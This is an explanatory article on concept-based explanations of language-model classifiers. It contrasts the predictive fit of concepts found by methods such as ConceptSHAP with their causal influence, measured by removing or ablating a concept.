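# Why the concepts used to explain a language model can have little effect on its predictions

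## What is a concept-based explanation, and what should it tell us?

A concept-based explanation explains a machine-learning model's output using ideas that a person can name. Many other methods score the raw pieces of an input, such as pixels or words, by how much each contributed to the output. For a model that sorts film reviews, a concept-based method might instead attribute a negative label to the review's remarks about acting and directing. Researchers developed the approach for image classifiers in the late 2010s and soon applied it to language models, the neural networks that process and generate text.

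*Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates concept-based explanation with a review that calls a film "a hot mess" and complains about its acting and directing. The classifier gives the label "negative" a probability of 90%. The candidate concepts for explaining this prediction are "acting", "directing" and "weather". "Weather" seems out of place in a film review, but it comes from the word "hot". Understanding how such a concept can end up in an explanation, and why that is a problem, requires some background on how the classifier gets from the review to the label.

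### From a review to a label

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes a token's vector from its previous value and the vectors of other tokens, so after a few layers the vector for "mess" can also depend on "hot" and "film". A hidden state is the vector for a token or a text at one of these layers, and it typically has hundreds or thousands of entries.

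To label a whole review, the model has to gather information from the text into a single token. BERT, an older and widely used language model, uses a special token that represents the entire input. A model that generates text from left to right uses the token just before the label. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) describes how information about the sentence accumulates in that token from layer to layer, until a last step converts its hidden state into a probability for each label.

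Explanation methods usually split the model in two at some layer. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) writes the lower part as Φ, which turns a review x into hidden states Φ(x), and the upper part as h, which turns those hidden states into label probabilities. The whole model is then f(x) = h(Φ(x)). Anything in the review that affects the label has to pass through Φ(x), so Φ(x) is a natural place to look for concepts.

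### Concepts as directions

The entries of a hidden state have no labels that tell us what they represent. Individual neurons, the network's smallest computing units, are hard to interpret too. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) explains that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Concept methods therefore look for a direction, which can combine many entries. Here, a concept is a vector c with as many entries as the hidden state, and researchers hope it matches an idea a person can name.

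A text's concept score measures how strongly its hidden state points along that direction. The basic calculation is an inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results. For example, if the vectors had only two entries and the direction for "acting" were (0.8, 0.6), a review with hidden state (3, 1) would score 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.0, and a review with hidden state (−1, 2) would score 0.4. The first review would count as much more about acting.

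The best-known evidence that directions can carry meaning comes from word vectors. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", which suggests a common direction for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects many later findings of this kind, including one for the sentiment of film reviews. It also lists exceptions, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Results can also depend heavily on how a concept is defined. Researchers used a linear method to read off the state of the board from a model trained on the game Othello. They reached 62–75% accuracy when they asked whether a square held a black or a white stone, and 99% when they asked for "my stone" or "your stone" instead.

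Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about directions is well defined only for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept. Labeling a direction "acting" is thus a hypothesis about one layer of one model, and the label may not hold in other layers or models.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the common assumption that the hidden state is a sum of concept vectors, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. If this were exactly true and we knew all the terms, we could remove a concept by subtracting its term. In practice, we only have estimates of the concepts' directions, and these can overlap.

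### Naming concepts in advance or discovering them

One way to find these directions is to choose a concept and search for it. In Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), an analyst collects examples of a concept and random counterexamples, trains a linear classifier to separate their hidden states, and uses the vector perpendicular to the boundary to represent the concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used TCAV to estimate how sensitive an image model's "zebra" output is to a small step in the "striped" direction.

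This kind of search is supervised, meaning that a person supplies the labelled examples. For film reviews, the analyst might gather passages about acting and compare them with random passages. The concept has a name from the start, but the analyst finds only the concepts she thought to look for. Feldhus and Kopf note that a fixed list may miss other things the model has learned to represent.

Unsupervised methods begin with the hidden states and need no examples of a concept:

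- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the hidden states vary most.
- K-means sorts the hidden states into clusters and can use the centre of each cluster as a concept.
- ConceptSHAP, the method of Yeh and colleagues, searches for directions whose scores are enough to recover the classifier's labels.
- A sparse autoencoder rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few active features out of many, in the hope, as *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) puts it in its account of the method, that each feature corresponds to a single concept.

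With these methods, a researcher names a direction last, by inspecting the texts that score highest on it and picking a word for what they have in common. When Yeh and colleagues applied ConceptSHAP to a classifier of film reviews, the top passages for one direction were full of "worst", "awful" and "waste", and those for another contained "excellent", "perfectly" and "wonderful". Those directions are easy to name. The passages for a further direction contained "movies", "like", "see" and "love", and the researchers could say only that it "seems to discuss the plot". If a direction's top passages contained "hot", "cold" and "sunny", a researcher might reasonably call it "weather". That name would describe the passages well but wouldn't explain what the direction does in the classifier.

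A local explanation covers one input, for example by saying that the model classified a review as negative because of its remarks about directing. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour across a class of inputs, for example by saying that complaints about directing generally make the model more likely to predict "negative". Local explanations are hard to generalise from, and Kim and colleagues warn that they can contradict each other for two inputs of the same class. Concepts can be used in both kinds of explanation, because a concept's direction stays the same for all texts while its score varies from text to text. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, display a concept globally as a cluster of words and locally as highlights in a text.

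### Three demands on an explanation

Zhao and colleagues ask three things of a concept-based explanation. It should match the model's predictions, so that someone who had only the concept scores could recover the model's label. Changing the feature that the explanation names should change the output. And people should be able to understand the explanation and use it, for example to predict which label the model will give a new text.

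They call these properties faithfulness, causality and explainability. Le Bail and colleagues use a similar trio, but they treat "faithful" as a synonym for "causal", so the word means different things in the two papers. To avoid confusion, we use the plainer terms "predictive fit" and "causal influence". Predictive fit is how well one can predict the output from the concepts, whatever the reason for the match. Causal influence is how much the output changes when one changes the concept and holds everything else fixed.

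A concept can predict a classifier's labels well without influencing them. In an invented example, 100 reviews contain the word "hot", 90 of them in the phrase "hot mess", and the classifier labels exactly those 90 as negative. Suppose also that the word "hot" alone is enough to give a review a high score for the concept "weather". The rule "if the weather score is high, expect a negative label" then agrees with the classifier on 90 of the 100 reviews, which makes it a respectable explanation by the standard of predictive fit.

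If we delete the word "hot" from all 90 negative reviews, the "weather" score drops, but each review still calls its film a mess. If "mess" was what caused the negative predictions, every label stays negative. In that case, the rule had a high success rate because "hot" and "mess" appear together, even though only "mess" affected the predictions.

Zhao and colleagues draw the same contrast in their illustration. Removing "directing" lowers the probability of "negative" from 90% to 60%, an impact of 30 percentage points. Removing "weather" leaves it at 90%, an impact of zero. These figures are illustrative, not measurements on a real classifier. The illustration also does not show how a concept is removed. One can remove it from the text, from the hidden state, or from a substitute network built to imitate the model, and the results may differ.

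The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the explanation. A reader who accepts "weather" as the reason would expect the model to rate "the film is a mess" more positively than "the film is a hot mess". She might also expect it to underrate a favourable review of a drama set during a heatwave. If the concept has no influence, she would be wrong about both. An explanation with predictive fit alone can be useful as long as new reviews resemble the old ones, but it is unreliable for working out what would happen if something were different.

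### Ice cream, ultraviolet light and sunburn

Statisticians have long dealt with the same problem. Ice cream sales and sunburn are correlated, meaning that when one is high, the other tends to be high too. But ice cream doesn't cause sunburn. Hot, sunny weather raises ice cream sales and also comes with strong ultraviolet light, which burns skin. The weather is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together although neither causes the other.

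We can distinguish a cause from a correlate by intervening, which means setting a variable's value ourselves instead of only observing it. If a town closed its ice cream shops for a week in July, sales would fall to zero but people would still get sunburned. If everyone stayed under a shade that blocked ultraviolet light, there would be less sunburn, however much ice cream they ate. The survey *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* gives the standard notation. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of an outcome Y among cases where we observe that X is x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when we set X to x. These probabilities differ for ice cream and sunburn because sunburn is more likely on days with high sales, but changing sales doesn't affect the chance of sunburn.

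Zhao and colleagues use this example as a model of what goes wrong in concept discovery. The review text corresponds to the hot weather because it produces everything in the hidden state. Some of the resulting features affect the label, as ultraviolet light affects the skin, while others only accompany those features, as ice cream sales do. A method that searches for concepts that predict the label has no basis for favoring one kind over the other.

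Correlation is enough for some purposes. A pharmacist could use ice cream sales to decide how much after-sun lotion to order. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) observe in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* that much of language processing has traditionally aimed for accurate prediction, so any correlation was acceptable. Explaining a classifier takes more than correlation, at least if the explanation is supposed to cover cases where the review changes.

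Causal effects are in one respect easier to study in a language model than in people. Feder and colleagues recall what statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that nobody can observe the same case both with and without the treatment. For example, a bather on a given afternoon was either in the shade or not, so we can't observe both outcomes for sunburn. But a classifier with fixed settings can process the same review twice, once with the concept and once without it, and the researcher can compare the two outputs.

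It is hard to change one concept without changing anything else. Deleting "hot" from "hot mess" also breaks up an idiom, which may have its own tone. Editing the hidden state has the same problem, because the directions that represent concepts overlap. Kim and colleagues found that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have directions that are far from perpendicular. Subtracting one would therefore remove part of the other. A large change in the output may then be partly due to a related concept, and a small change may mean that a related concept still provides the same information.

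Ice cream sales and ultraviolet light both predict sunburn, but only ultraviolet light causes it. Similarly, the concepts "weather" and "directing" may both predict a classifier's labels. The question is when a concept that predicts the output also helps produce it.

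## How does ConceptSHAP find concepts, and what does its score measure?

Yeh and colleagues built ConceptSHAP to find concepts with high predictive fit. They objected that an analyst could use TCAV to find ten concepts that each matter to a class and still be unable to explain most of the classifier's predictions. They instead look for a set of concepts that is sufficient to predict the label, then divide the credit for the set's success among its members. The name ConceptSHAP strictly refers only to this division of credit, but it is also shorthand for the whole method.

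### Training the concepts

The method starts from the split into lower layers Φ and upper layers h. For film reviews, Yeh and colleagues treat ten consecutive words as a passage with its own hidden state. They then build a detour through the concepts:

1. Take the inner product of each passage's hidden state with each of the m concept vectors. All these vectors have length 1, so the results lie between −1 and 1.
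2. Set every result below a threshold β to zero. A low inner product shows only that the passage is not close to the concept, so differences between low values mean little. For film reviews β is 0.3.
3. Rescale the m numbers for each passage so that together they form a vector of length 1. The numbers for all passages make up the review's concept scores, v(x).
4. Feed the scores into a decoder g, a two-layer network with 500 hidden units, which turns them back into hidden states.
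5. Run the rebuilt hidden states through the classifier's own upper layers h to get label probabilities.

Suppose there are four concepts and a passage's inner products with them are 0.45, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.10. The threshold sets the second and fourth to zero, and rescaling then gives 0.6, 0, 0.8 and 0. The decoder receives only these four numbers, though the passage's hidden state may have hundreds of entries. The surrogate, which stands in for the original classifier, is the path from the scores through the decoder and the upper layers to a label.

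Training adjusts the concept vectors and the decoder together, in many small steps, to maximise

log h_y(g(v(x))) + R(c)

over the training reviews. Here y is the review's label in the dataset, and h_y is the probability that the surrogate gives to that label. The classifier's own layers keep their settings, which makes training cheap. The film-review concepts took less than 20 minutes on a single graphics card.

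The term R(c), called a regulariser, is there to make the concepts easier to understand:

R(c) = λ₁ × (average inner product between a concept and its K closest passages) − λ₂ × (average inner product between two different concepts)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts. If a concept lies close to its top K passages, those passages should resemble one another, so a person can name them. Subtracting the similarity between concepts discourages near-copies but doesn't rule them out. In an experiment with animal photographs, Yeh and colleagues trained 70 concepts and discarded 17 because they were almost identical to others.

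Both parts of the objective concern the surrogate and the geometry of the concept vectors, and neither depends on how changing a concept would affect the original classifier's predictions.

### Completeness

To measure how sufficient a set of concepts is, Yeh and colleagues define its completeness, written η (eta):

η(c₁, …, cₘ) = (max_g P[y = label from h(g(v(x)))] − r) / (P[y = label from f(x)] − r)

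P[…] is the share of validation examples for which the statement in brackets is true. The numerator contains the surrogate's accuracy with the best possible decoder g, and the denominator contains the accuracy of the original classifier f. Because r, the accuracy of random guessing, is subtracted from both, completeness is 0 if the surrogate is no more accurate than guessing and 1 if it is as accurate as the classifier.

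For the film reviews, the classifier's accuracy was 0.9 and the completeness of four concepts was 0.97. Guessing between two labels gives an accuracy of 0.5, so the surrogate's accuracy must have been about 0.5 + 0.97 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.888, slightly below the classifier's.

We can't tell from these accuracies how often the surrogate and the classifier agreed. They would agree on 98.8% of reviews if the surrogate made all of the classifier's mistakes and a few more, but on only 78.8% if their mistakes never overlapped. Heavy overlap is more likely, because both use the same hidden states and upper layers. But completeness compares the surrogate and the classifier each with the true labels, so it differs from recovery accuracy, which is the share of texts on which the surrogate reproduces the classifier's label.

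The choice of the best decoder, g, matters even more. Yeh and colleagues keep the original upper layers, h, in the surrogate partly so that completeness will reflect the particular model. But the formula allows g to be any function from concept scores to hidden states. A decoder could store two hidden states, one from a real review that the classifier labels negative and one from a real review that it labels positive. It could then output the first whenever the concept scores made a negative label more likely, and the second otherwise. The upper layers would only convert that hidden state into the label the decoder had already determined.

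With an unrestricted decoder, the numerator is therefore the best possible accuracy at predicting the true label from the concept scores. The upper layers hardly matter, as long as they can produce each label. A decoder with 500 hidden units has less freedom, so the upper layers have some influence in practice. Still, completeness essentially measures the information in the concept scores. Yeh and colleagues note that one can apply the measure to a dataset without a model, by replacing f(x) with the true label and the layers with identity functions.

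A concept like "weather" can therefore get a high score if it correlates with negative reviews. A decoder can map it to a hidden state that produces the prediction "negative", even if the original upper layers don't use the weather direction.

In practice nobody can search through all decoders, so Yeh and colleagues train one jointly with the concepts. They explain that it ends up at a local optimum, a setting that small adjustments cannot improve. A better decoder may still exist, so apart from sampling error, a reported completeness can be too low but not too high.

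### What completeness captures that sensitivity misses

Completeness has an advantage over sensitivity scores such as TCAV's, which estimate how the output responds to a small step along one concept. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this advantage with the logical operation XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. When XOR is chained over more inputs, the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1.

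Suppose the inputs are independent coin flips and each is a concept. With two concepts, A and B, switching A from 0 to 1 turns the output on if B is 0 and off if B is 1. A score that assumes A always pushes the output in one direction may miss its effect, even though A and B together fully determine the output. Completeness is 1 for the pair and 0 for either concept alone, because knowing one coin flip leaves the output equally likely to be on or off. In a chain of any length, leaving out a single concept also reduces completeness to 0.

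One reviewer of the paper by Yeh and colleagues called this example more pathological than typical. Concepts usually carry some information on their own, and the reviewer pointed out that completeness can reflect this partial information too, although the XOR example doesn't show it. The example still establishes that judging concepts one at a time doesn't always work, which complicates the next step of giving each concept its own score.

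### Dividing the credit

Yeh and colleagues borrow their solution from Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game fairly among the players. In ConceptSHAP the players are concepts and the proceeds are completeness. Imagine adding the concepts one by one, in some order, and noting how much completeness rises when concept cᵢ joins. The concept's Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders. As a formula:

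sᵢ = Σ_S [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] × [η(S ∪ {cᵢ}) − η(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of concepts that does not contain cᵢ, including the empty set. |S| is the number of concepts in S, m is the total number of concepts, and ! means factorial (4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). The last bracket is the gain from adding cᵢ to S. The fraction before it is the share of all orderings of the concepts in which exactly the members of S come before cᵢ. With four concepts, for example, there are 24 orderings, and cᵢ comes first in six of them, so its completeness on its own has a weight of 1/4.

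Shapley values are the only way to divide completeness that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the completeness of the full set.
- Symmetry: two concepts that always add the same amount get the same value.
- Dummy: a concept that never changes completeness gets zero.
- Additivity: if one adds two completeness measures together, each concept's value for the total is the sum of its values for the two measures.

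The dummy axiom applies to completeness, not to the classifier's output, so it doesn't rule out credit for concepts that the classifier ignores. Even if the upper layers ignore a concept, it raises completeness when its score helps a decoder predict the label. The concept is then not a dummy under the axiom and can receive credit.

Shapley values also average away a difference that matters a great deal when someone removes a concept. Compare the XOR pair with two exact duplicates, each of which is enough to predict the label perfectly:

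| | Completeness of A alone | Completeness of B alone | Completeness of both | Value of each concept | Loss in completeness if one is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR pair | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Duplicates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Adding the second concept produces the whole gain in completeness for the XOR pair, while adding the first produces it for the duplicates. Averaged over both orders, each concept scores 0.5 in either pair. Yet removing one concept eliminates the XOR pair's completeness and leaves the duplicates' completeness unchanged. A high ConceptSHAP value therefore doesn't imply a large loss when the concept is removed, even within the surrogate.

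ConceptSHAP can also score a concept for a single class by counting only the examples with that label. In the experiment with animal photographs, a concept whose top images showed grass was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Yeh and colleagues explain that all these animals appear in prairie. Grass is therefore informative about the label, but we can't tell from the score whether the classifier relied on the grass or on the animal.

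### Four concepts in film reviews

Yeh and colleagues applied the method to IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, using 37,500 for training and 12,500 for testing. The classifier was a four-layer convolutional network, which processes text by sliding small filters over neighbouring words. Zhao and colleagues later applied ConceptSHAP to much more complex models, such as BERT, T5 and Llama.

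Three of the four concepts are familiar: direct abuse (concept 1), the plot (concept 3) and praise (concept 4). Concept 2 is negative, like concept 1, but it includes milder complaints with words such as "not", "too" and "even", as well as ratings of 1 or 2.

To check that the concepts were useful, the researchers took the 500 passages closest to each concept, drew five at random and appended them to every test review. They then compared the classifier's average score, where a higher score is more positive, with its original average of 0.516. A peer reviewer had asked for a control, since any strange text at the end of a review might affect the classifier. In the control added to the published version, appending five random sentences gave an average of 0.498.

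| Concept | ConceptSHAP value | Average score after appending | Change from 0.516 | Difference from the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct abuse) | 0.280 | 0.103 | −0.413 | −0.395 |
| 2 (milder complaints) | 0.306 | 0.364 | −0.152 | −0.134 |
| 3 (plot) | 0.174 | 0.594 | +0.078 | +0.096 |
| 4 (praise) | 0.141 | 0.678 | +0.162 | +0.180 |

This experiment is an intervention on the original classifier, so it provides a kind of evidence that completeness cannot. The appended passages clearly changed the output in the directions one would expect from their words. The control shows that extra text alone does not explain the changes.

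But the sizes of the changes don't match the ConceptSHAP values. The concepts rank 2, 1, 3, 4 by value, but 1, 4, 2, 3 by size of change, with or without the control. Concept 1 moved the average almost three times as far as concept 2 despite its slightly lower value, and concept 4 has the lowest value but produced the second-largest change. Yeh and colleagues discuss only concepts 1 and 2. They suggest that concept 2 may add more to completeness because it helps to detect weakly negative reviews that concept 1 cannot explain. This is plausible, because a concept that settles difficult cases can improve accuracy a lot without strongly affecting the average review, but the appending experiment does not test this hypothesis.

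The two rankings also measure different things. Completeness counts correct labels, while the appending test tracks an average score, which can change substantially without any label changing. Adding praise can do little to raise the score of a review that is already very positive, so the result depends on the mix of reviews. Ten words of real text also rarely contain only one concept. A passage close to concept 1 may also score highly on concept 2, and the classifier may respond to words in it, such as "awful", through some other direction. The experiment shows that typical passages have an effect, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the concept's direction or show what removing the concept would do.

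The values have another oddity. By the efficiency axiom they should add up to the completeness of the full set, which is 0.97, but they add up to 0.901. Rounding could account for less than 0.01 of the gap of 0.069. Yeh and colleagues don't comment on it, and there are at least three possible explanations:

- Strictly, Shapley values add up to the completeness of the full set minus that of the empty set. With no concepts, a surrogate can only give every review the same label. To close the gap, that label would have to be correct for about 52.8% of the test reviews, which is unlikely because IMDB as a whole has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.
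- Yeh and colleagues used a regression method to calculate the values. If the regression did not force the values to add up to the right total, they could have drifted away from it.
- The value of 0.97 may come from a different training run from the one behind the ConceptSHAP values, with a better decoder.

The published figures don't show which explanation is right. The gap is more than twice the 0.026 difference between concepts 1 and 2, which is a reason to give small differences little weight. The gap alone would not explain why the two rankings differ on concept 4.

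### What can be proved about such scores

More recent work gives some mathematical guarantees for methods of this kind. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, describe many concept methods as an encoder, which turns hidden states into concept scores, followed by a decoder, which turns the scores back into hidden states. They define three errors, each a root-mean-square average over inputs:

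- The reconstruction error is the distance between the original hidden state and the rebuilt one.
- The fidelity error is the distance between the classifier's output and the surrogate's output.
- The model completeness error is the smallest distance from the classifier's output that any function of the concept scores could achieve.

They prove that

model completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

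The left-hand inequality holds because the surrogate is a function of the concept scores, so the best such function must do at least as well. L limits how much the upper layers can amplify a difference between two hidden states. If L is 3 and the reconstruction error is 0.1, the fidelity error is at most 0.3. Yeh and colleagues had worried in an appendix that a small error in the hidden state could grow into a large error in the output, and L limits that growth.

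Kůr and colleagues found the bound rather loose on ResNet-50, an image classifier. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound when they split the network before its final layer, and about a tenth when they split it slightly earlier. But the surrogate was close to the best they could find, since training new functions to predict the classifier's output from the concept scores reduced the error by at most about 9%.

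These results apply only indirectly to ConceptSHAP. The framework measures the surrogate's error against the classifier's own outputs, whereas Yeh and colleagues use the true labels. ConceptSHAP also trains its decoder to produce the right label rather than to reconstruct the hidden state, so its reconstruction error could be large even when its completeness is high. The bound would then be true but uninformative. Kůr and colleagues also prove results about how individual concepts contribute to a single output, but ConceptSHAP divides up one score for the whole dataset.

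Even a perfect reconstruction would not show whether any one concept affects the output. If a hidden state has 300 entries, its plain inner products with any 300 perpendicular directions are enough to rebuild it exactly, even if the directions are chosen at random. All three errors would be zero, and the guarantee would correctly imply that no information was missing. But any one of those directions might still match no idea or have little effect on the output.

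### True to the model or true to the data?

A long-running dispute about Shapley values concerns the same issue. Analysts often use these values to explain how input features, such as a loan applicant's income, contribute to a prediction. To do so, they need to decide what a model "predicts" when only some of the features are known. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two answers. If S is the set of known features, with values x_S, then:

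- The conditional version uses E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the model's average output among cases where we observe these values. (Chen and colleagues call it "observational".)
- The interventional version uses E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], the average output when we set these values ourselves and let the other features vary independently of them.

The interventional and conditional versions differ when features are correlated. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict whether people would die within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so changing it could not affect the prediction. The interventional version therefore gave it no credit, but the conditional version gave it some because it carries information about the features the model used.

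Neither interventional nor conditional values are always better. Chen and colleagues took a model of loan defaults and moved each applicant's most important features to their average values, as if the applicant were trying to qualify for a loan. Choosing the features by interventional values lowered the predicted risk much more than choosing them by conditional values. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes. Conditional values found more of the 40, because the model used only some of the genes in each correlated group and conditional values also gave credit to the others. Chen and colleagues describe the interventional version as true to the model and the conditional version as true to the data.

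Researchers still disagree about whether to use the conditional or the interventional version. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this choice as often the most important one in this kind of explanation. According to that paper, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland reply that the interventional version tests the model on combinations of features that never occur in the data, which can produce implausibly large values for highly correlated features.

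Chen and colleagues don't discuss ConceptSHAP, but its definition makes it close to conditional Shapley values. Computing the completeness of a subset of concepts involves finding the decoder that predicts best from those concepts' scores. This decoder can use any correlation between the concepts in the subset and the ones left out. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) identifies the need to model such dependencies as a disadvantage of the conditional version, and in ConceptSHAP the decoder models them. ConceptSHAP is even further removed from the model than the usual conditional version, which averages the model's own outputs, because completeness measures how often the surrogate gives the true label.

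When features are independent, the conditional and interventional versions agree. This limits what one can conclude from the most successful test of ConceptSHAP. Yeh and colleagues created images containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels. People who looked at each concept's top images identified all five relevant shapes, compared with an average of 3.9 for PCA and 3.75 for k-means. But a separate coin flip decided whether each shape appeared, so the shapes were independent, unlike the words in a film review. An irrelevant shape therefore could not become a good predictor by appearing with a relevant one.

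Like the loan applicant, someone who asks why a classifier labeled a review negative wants to know what the model responded to, so she needs an explanation that is true to the model. Chen and colleagues consider this the right choice for most uses of explainable AI. A ConceptSHAP value is closer to what the geneticist wants, because it measures how much a concept helps to predict the label given everything that tends to occur alongside it.

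## How is a concept's impact measured, and how small has it turned out to be?

To find out whether a concept helps to produce a label, we can remove it and see what happens. Statisticians call the resulting difference a treatment effect. Let T = 1 mean that a case receives some treatment and T = 0 that it doesn't. The individual treatment effect for a case x is

ITE(x) = E[y | do(T = 1), X = x] − E[y | do(T = 0), X = x]

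E[…] is the expected value of the outcome y, and do(…) again means that we set T ourselves. The average treatment effect, or ATE, is the average of ITE(x) over all cases. We can calculate every individual effect because a classifier can process the same review with and without the treatment.

Zhao and colleagues treat the removal of a concept as the treatment. They define the impact of concept cᵢ on a text x as

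I(cᵢ, x) = E[y | X = x, cᵢ = 0] − E[y | X = x, cᵢ = cᵢ]

A concept's impact is the output with the concept's score set to zero minus the output with the score intact. In a film-review illustration, the impact of "directing" is −0.3 because removing it lowers the probability of "negative" by 30 percentage points.

Positive and negative changes can cancel out when we average them. If removing a concept raises the probability of "negative" by 0.2 on half of the reviews and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half, the average change is zero, although every output changed. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues therefore ignore the sign of each change and average the sizes, first over the test texts and then over all the concepts, to get the average impact.

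Their second measure, the accuracy change, uses labels instead of probabilities. With m concepts in the set C, it is

ΔAcc = (1/m) × Σᵢ |Acc(C) − Acc(C without cᵢ)|

Acc is the surrogate's recovery accuracy. Suppose it is 96% with all ten concepts and 94% without "directing", and that removing any one of the other nine makes no difference. Averaged over the ten concepts, the accuracy change is 2/10 = 0.2 percentage points. The average can therefore be low even when one of the concepts matters.

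### Two places to remove a concept

Both measures describe the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues set one concept score to zero, use the decoder to build a hidden state from the remaining scores, and run that state through the classifier's upper layers. They compare the result with the surrogate's output when all the scores are intact. In this comparison, the classifier's own hidden state for the review is used only to compute the concept scores.

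One could instead erase the concept from that hidden state. For a direction c of length 1, this means replacing Φ(x) with

Φ(x) − (Φ(x) · c) c

In the earlier example, a review has hidden state (3, 1) and the "acting" direction is (0.8, 0.6). The review's score is 3.0, so we subtract 3.0 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2.4, 1.8) and get (0.6, −0.8). The new score is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The subtraction leaves everything perpendicular to the direction unchanged, including information that the ten concepts don't capture. The upper layers then process the edited state directly, without a decoder.

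Removing a concept from the surrogate and erasing it from the hidden state can give opposite results. If the decoder turns a high "weather" score into a "negative" label, setting that score to zero can change the surrogate's label even though the classifier doesn't use the weather direction. Conversely, if the decoder can build nearly the same hidden state from the other nine scores, the concept would have little impact in the surrogate, although erasing its direction from the real hidden state might change the classifier's label. A low impact in these experiments is therefore a finding about the surrogate. It is evidence about the classifier only to the extent that the two work in a similar way, which they may not do even when their labels match.

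Concept methods for images differ even more in where they remove a concept. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) list methods that paint over the relevant pixels in grey, fill them in with plausible scenery, set some of the model's weights to zero, or set concept scores to zero and rebuild the hidden state. They note that almost every new method comes with its own removal test, so the published figures are hard to compare.

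### What zero means

Setting a number to zero can mislead a model as well as remove information. Suppose the inner product of each review's hidden state with some direction lies between 4 and 8, near 4 for negative reviews and near 8 for positive ones. Erasing the direction changes every inner product to 0, which is lower than even the most negative review's. The model might then label a positive review "negative" because its new hidden state resembles that of an extreme complaint, and not because information is missing. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) separates the effect of missing information from this misleading effect, which it calls spoofing.

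The literature on circuits, which are sets of components that together perform some task in a model, has several alternatives to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary value to the model and lists the main ones:

- Mean ablation inserts the average value over some set of texts, which would be about 6 in the example.
- Resample ablation inserts the value from another text, often a version of the original with a crucial word changed.
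- Optimal ablation inserts the constant that harms the model's performance least, to keep spoofing to a minimum.
- Gaussian noising adds random noise to the vectors for the input tokens.

According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), zeros and noise can both push a model far from its usual activations, while the mean and resampled values keep it closer. However, using the mean or resampled values removes only information that varies across the chosen texts. If every text is a film review, replacing a value with its mean preserves the information that the text is a film review.

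A hidden state can be abnormal even when each of its values is normal on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this with a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. In the example, natural hidden states have two entries and lie within a circle of radius 1, including (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. The researchers also examined three common ways of editing the hidden states of real models. In each case, the edited states differed from natural ones by more than natural states differ among themselves.

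Such a difference may not matter. If a direction has no effect on the next layer, we can change the hidden state along it by any amount without affecting the output. But Grant and colleagues also built small examples in which an unnatural state activated a pathway that natural inputs never use. In some of these, the output was what the researcher expected, so the experiment seemed to confirm a mechanism that did not operate on ordinary inputs. They stress that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim a researcher wants to make.

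How much this worry applies to the concept experiments depends on the method. ConceptSHAP already sets every score below its threshold to zero, so zero is a common value for any one concept. But removing a concept leaves the scores of related concepts unchanged, which makes the combination unusual. A review full of insults could end up with a score of zero for direct abuse and a high score for milder complaints. With PCA, a score normally measures the distance from the average hidden state along a direction. If Zhao and colleagues used PCA in this standard way, setting one of its scores to zero is close to mean ablation, so an unusual hidden state is unlikely to explain a tiny impact.

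Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests altogether, arguing that no baseline is known to remove a concept cleanly and that models behave unpredictably on unnatural states. They prefer to compare the model's outputs with those of a simple linear surrogate. This avoids unnatural states, but without an intervention it measures only how well the surrogate predicts the model's outputs.

### Counting the changes

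Apart from the accuracy change, Le Bail and colleagues define two further measures of what happens when one removes a concept from the surrogate:

- The label-flip rate is the share of texts whose label changes.
- The total variation distance is half the sum of the changes in the label probabilities, ignoring signs.

In the "directing" example, the probability of "negative" falls from 90% to 60% and that of "positive" rises from 10% to 40%. The total variation distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The label is still "negative", so there is no flip and recovery accuracy does not change. On a borderline review, a fall in the probability of "negative" from 52% to 48% flips the label, although the distance is only 0.04.

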